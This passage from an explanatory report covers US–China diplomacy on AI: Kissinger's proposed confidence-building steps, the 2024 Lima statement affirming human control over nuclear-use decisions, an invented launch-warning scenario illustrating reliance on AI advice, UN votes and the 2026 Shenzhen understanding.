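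The exchange would have been the nearest thing yet to Kissinger's "baby steps". A government can explain how it looks for a danger without revealing what it found, so sharing testing methods is easier than sharing capabilities and would avoid some of the disclosure problem that had worried Kissinger since 2021. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wanted the two governments to go on to discuss what developers must do before they release a system, a question Kissinger and Allison had assigned to an American commission.

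### Confidence-building or arms control?

Erica Lonergan, a scholar of international security, argues that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control. They would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them, and they have no mechanism for enforcement or verification. She prefers to call them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, and so may reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She thinks both governments have reason to want such measures because, although they compete hard over military AI, both worry about its effects on decisions about nuclear weapons. In 2021 China officially warned that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation.

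The classification is right, because a government can join the dialogue, answer every call on the channel and still build and deploy whatever it likes. Yuyuan Tantian's suggestion would begin to change this by making incident reporting mandatory, with consequences for silence. Compliance would still be hard to verify. The July attack became public because it reached another company's systems, and a government might never learn of a failure that stayed inside a foreign laboratory.

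Kissinger's proposed first steps were mostly confidence-building measures. Advisers who can reach each other quickly, regular meetings and an exchange of selected material would not themselves limit AI. He called them steps towards arms control, and the Cold War offers some support for that idea. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963. In September 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and eight months later they signed the first SALT agreements. The same negotiators had worked on both, so the notification agreement may have been more a by-product of the arms talks than a cause of their success. It was also a formal commitment, and no comparable duty to report AI incidents has been published.

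A channel is useful only if the other government answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. An AI incident would probably be more ambiguous than a balloon, and the government responsible might not understand it for days. Agreed definitions and routine contact would help more than the equipment, so it matters whether officials met in November.

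### The rejection of global regulation

The final stage of Kissinger and Allison's plan is the least likely to be carried out. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, and in November 2026 Trump himself rejected global regulation of the technology.

Trump's position leaves room for a bilateral dialogue, and Kissinger and Allison also thought the two leading powers should begin by themselves. Unlike Trump, they believed the world would need a global order for AI "in the longer run". China takes much the same view. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and 玉渊谭天 wanted the talks with Washington to include the views of more countries. An agency modelled on the IAEA would need the consent of both powers, and Trump currently opposes one.

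| Proposal | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups of advisers with rapid access to each other | Partly carried out through the Sullivan–Wang and Bessent–He channels, neither created for AI | From May 2023 |
| Leaders' meetings once or twice a year | Carried out, with three meetings in 2026 | November 2023 to November 2026 |
| "Baby steps": showing each other material on new capabilities | Bessent announced an exchange of testing methods; not confirmed | November 2026 |
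| Private Biden–Xi conversation on AI around the APEC meeting | Partly carried out at Woodside, as one subject among several; led to one day of talks in Geneva | 15 November 2023; 14 May 2024 |
| Advisory group of scientists on the Track II model | Private dialogues exist, but the leaders did not create them | From 2019 |
| US national commission | Not created under Biden; a House task force reported instead | December 2024 |
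| Mandatory monitoring of computing capacity and stress tests before release | Biden ordered companies to report computing capacity and test results; Trump revoked the order | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| Formal negotiations on an international framework | Not begun between the two powers; they agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel | September 2026 |
| Agency comparable to the IAEA | Not created; Trump rejected global regulation | November 2026 |

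## What does the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons commit each side to?

The Lima statement of 16 November 2024 is the clearest limit on AI that the American and Chinese governments have both put in writing. Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not legally binding, and it leaves both armed forces free to use AI in almost everything that leads up to that decision.

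### How the statement came about

The United States had already adopted the principle. The Biden administration promised in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar pledge that year. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

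China was reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces with Washington. Officials held talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, but the talks then stalled, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024), a Reuters report. The AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 probably did not cover nuclear decisions. In September 2024, about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul endorsed a document on military AI that included the principle of human control over nuclear use, but China declined to sign it.

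Two months later Xi accepted the principle. When a reporter in Lima asked Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan how Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan replied that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside a year earlier, and he left the reporter "to fill in the gaps", according to the White House transcript. One plausible reason for the change is that China gave up little by agreeing. Its official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, and a country that plans only to retaliate has less need for the speed of an automated launch. Xi may also have wanted to keep relations steady while the American presidency changed hands, since he told Biden that China would work with the next administration for a smooth transition.

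Sullivan was modest about what the statement would achieve. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and build from basic principles. He did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. He was describing a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. When a reporter asked whether Donald Trump, who would take office in two months, would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

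Nothing in the official accounts connects the Lima statement to Kissinger. Sullivan did not mention him when explaining its purpose, and the United States had made the underlying pledge seven months before the Economist interview. Kissinger met Xi in Beijing in July 2023 and could have raised his concerns about AI, but neither the meeting nor the fact that the statement came after his warning shows that he influenced the statement.

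### The American and Chinese texts

According to the White House summary, or readout, of their meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed a "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published its own readout, and the two leaders did not sign a joint document.

The English version of the Chinese readout has almost the same sentence, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed". Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints the two texts together. In the American text, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI and improve its safety, and stressed that they should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese text includes neither point, but it mentions international cooperation and AI "for good and for all".

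The American sentence on nuclear weapons does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", but it appears in a paragraph about AI. The connection is closer in the Chinese-language report by Han and Yang, two journalists at the state news agency Xinhua, where the nuclear clause is part of the sentence on AI governance. Xinhua's short English item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), is more explicit, adding the phrase "instead of AI". Both governments therefore seem to have understood the sentence in the same way.

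The statement is still a weak commitment. The leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control but did not promise any particular action, and "maintain" implies that humans already had control and that nothing had to change. Neither government defined "control" or explained which human should have it. Sullivan himself called the statement nuclear risk reduction, meaning efforts to avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, by which he meant limits on the number of weapons and where states deploy them. It barely qualifies as arms control under the broader definition, which includes informal limits.

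### The steps before a launch

The decision to use nuclear weapons is only one of several steps in nuclear command and control. Satellites detect the heat of incoming missiles' rocket engines, and radars pick up the missiles later in flight. Officers then assess whether the attack is real, who launched it and where it is heading. Commanders advise the national leader on possible responses, most of which planners have prepared long in advance. The leader decides, and the order travels over communications networks to submarines, silos and air bases, where crews check that it is authentic before carrying it out. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes much less.

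AI could help at each of these stages. It might pick out a faint launch in noisy satellite data, estimate the probability that an alarm is genuine, rank the options for a response, or send an order around a damaged link. The Lima sentence covers only the decision. Read literally, it allows a government to automate detection, assessment, advice and transmission as long as one person says yes or no. A person who depends entirely on a machine's account of events arguably does not really control the decision, but neither government has publicly said that it reads the sentence that broadly.

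The earlier stages matter because human judgement there has already stopped a false alarm from going further. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the sensors. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to assess warnings, and a government could now give that job to a machine without departing from the Lima sentence.

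### An invented example

In an example with an invented country and figures, a nuclear-armed state has authorised a senior officer to order a launch if its political leaders do not answer. One night its AI warning system reports 30 missiles approaching, puts the probability of a real attack at 96%, and recommends launching the country's own missiles before the attack destroys them. The first impact is eleven minutes away. The leaders do not answer, and the officer has four minutes to approve the recommendation.

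The officer has no time to examine the sensor data, and the system has been right in every exercise. If the officer refuses and the alarm is genuine, the country will lose most of its missiles, so the officer approves.

A human has made the decision, so the country has kept to the Lima sentence. But the AI system had largely shaped the choice before the officer saw it, by classifying the signals as missiles, supplying the probability and proposing a single course of action. The 96% also deserves less trust than it seems to. Nobody has ever had to detect a real nuclear missile attack, so the figure must rest mostly on simulations and exercises. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, in an analysis for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warn that a system that does well in simulations may struggle in actual operations. They add that a model's recommendations can look more objective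 than a human assessment, so operators under pressure may rely on them too much.

Kissinger told The Economist in 2023 that it was not always possible in practice to keep a human in the chain of decision. Biden and Xi affirmed that a human must remain in it for nuclear weapons. In the example, the human remains but has very little room to disagree. That is closer to the worry Kissinger expressed on CBS in the same month as the Economist interview, about machine advice that a president cannot double-check. A rule to address this would have to apply earlier in the process. It might require a person to confirm any warning with a second, independent type of sensor.

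### How much is the promise worth?

Supporters of the Lima statement can point out that China had never said this before, as The Public's Radio (2024) reported. The statement also joined nuclear arms and AI, two subjects on which the countries had made little progress separately. A statement can stay in use for decades without limiting any weapons, as happened after Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty, including China, jointly repeated it in January 2022, and diplomats still cite it.

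One argument against the statement is that each side may have promised only to refrain from something it had no wish to do. Sullivan himself remarked that nobody was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow a system that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The statement also lacks verification, as would any limit on software inside a command bunker, and a breach might become visible only in a war.

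The sceptics are right about the immediate effect, since nobody has shown that either country changed a weapon, a procedure or a plan because of the Lima statement. But a promise can be useful even if both sides already intend to keep it, because intentions change. The US Defense Department expects China to hold many more of its weapons at higher readiness by 2030, according to Dawn, and forces ready to launch quickly have more reason to automate. A Chinese or American official who opposed automation could now cite their own leader's words. This benefit is small but would grow if the two governments agreed on what human control requires.

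Perry World House thinks they may have time to do so. It argues that agreements made now would stay relevant for years because armed forces can adopt AI only slowly, and that this matters more here than the speed of AI research. This argument weakens Kissinger and Allison's case for urgency on nuclear weapons, where one might expect it to be strongest.

### American policy after Lima

The United States has set itself stricter rules than the one it agreed with China. On 24 October 2024, three weeks before the Lima statement, the Biden administration issued a framework on AI for national security agencies. It forbids them to use AI to remove a human from "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Agencies can obtain waivers from some other parts of the framework but not from this one (Liang 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*).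 "Informing" covers assessment and advice, and "executing" covers transmission. An American version of the invented example might therefore comply with the Lima sentence but break the framework if no human had checked the warning.

A president can withdraw such a framework, but Congress gave the principle a firmer basis in the defence act that Biden signed in December 2024. The act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. This protects human control over carrying out the decision better than over the steps that lead to it.

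US nuclear forces are using more AI. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech given in July, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quoted the head of US Strategic Command, which runs those forces. The commander had said in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped analyse vast streams of data. Kimball warned that greater speed could weaken human oversight of both nuclear decisions and the plans behind them. Using AI to analyse data does not conflict with the Lima statement, which does not restrict it.

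### The United Nations and the Nonproliferation Treaty

A year after Lima, other countries tried to widen the principle in a UN General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025). They took note of the American and Chinese affirmation, urged others to make similar ones, and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. They also urged nuclear powers to publish doctrines explaining how they would ensure this.

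The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China abstained. RSIS reports that the United States, Britain and France objected because the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, and that China's reasoning was similar. The votes are the best public evidence of how far Washington and Beijing want the Lima principle to extend. Both accept human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but want to keep the option of using AI in the rest of the nuclear command system.

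The United States had a broader objection to UN work on military AI. In 2025 it voted against a more general resolution on the subject, after supporting a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. UN members held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in 2026. Many participants stressed that humans must make nuclear decisions, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* in Arms Control Today.

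The members of the Nonproliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, could have adopted common language on AI at their review conference in spring 2026. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome document, and so without a shared commitment on AI, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, had expired in February.

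### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi may have gone further than the Lima statement when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two months after they had agreed to set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

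These versions would have very different effects. Both navies have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person would react too slowly. A rule covering any military decision could restrict these guns, but a rule about launching major operations would not. Being "involved," as the officer in the invented example certainly was, is also a weaker requirement than having control, the word used in Lima.

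No written statement released after the talks recorded the agreement that Bessent described. China's account included a general call to keep AI under human control, but not his rule about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding covers more kinds of force than the Lima statement, but holding either government to it is harder because the only detailed version comes from one American official in a television interview. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put it in writing.
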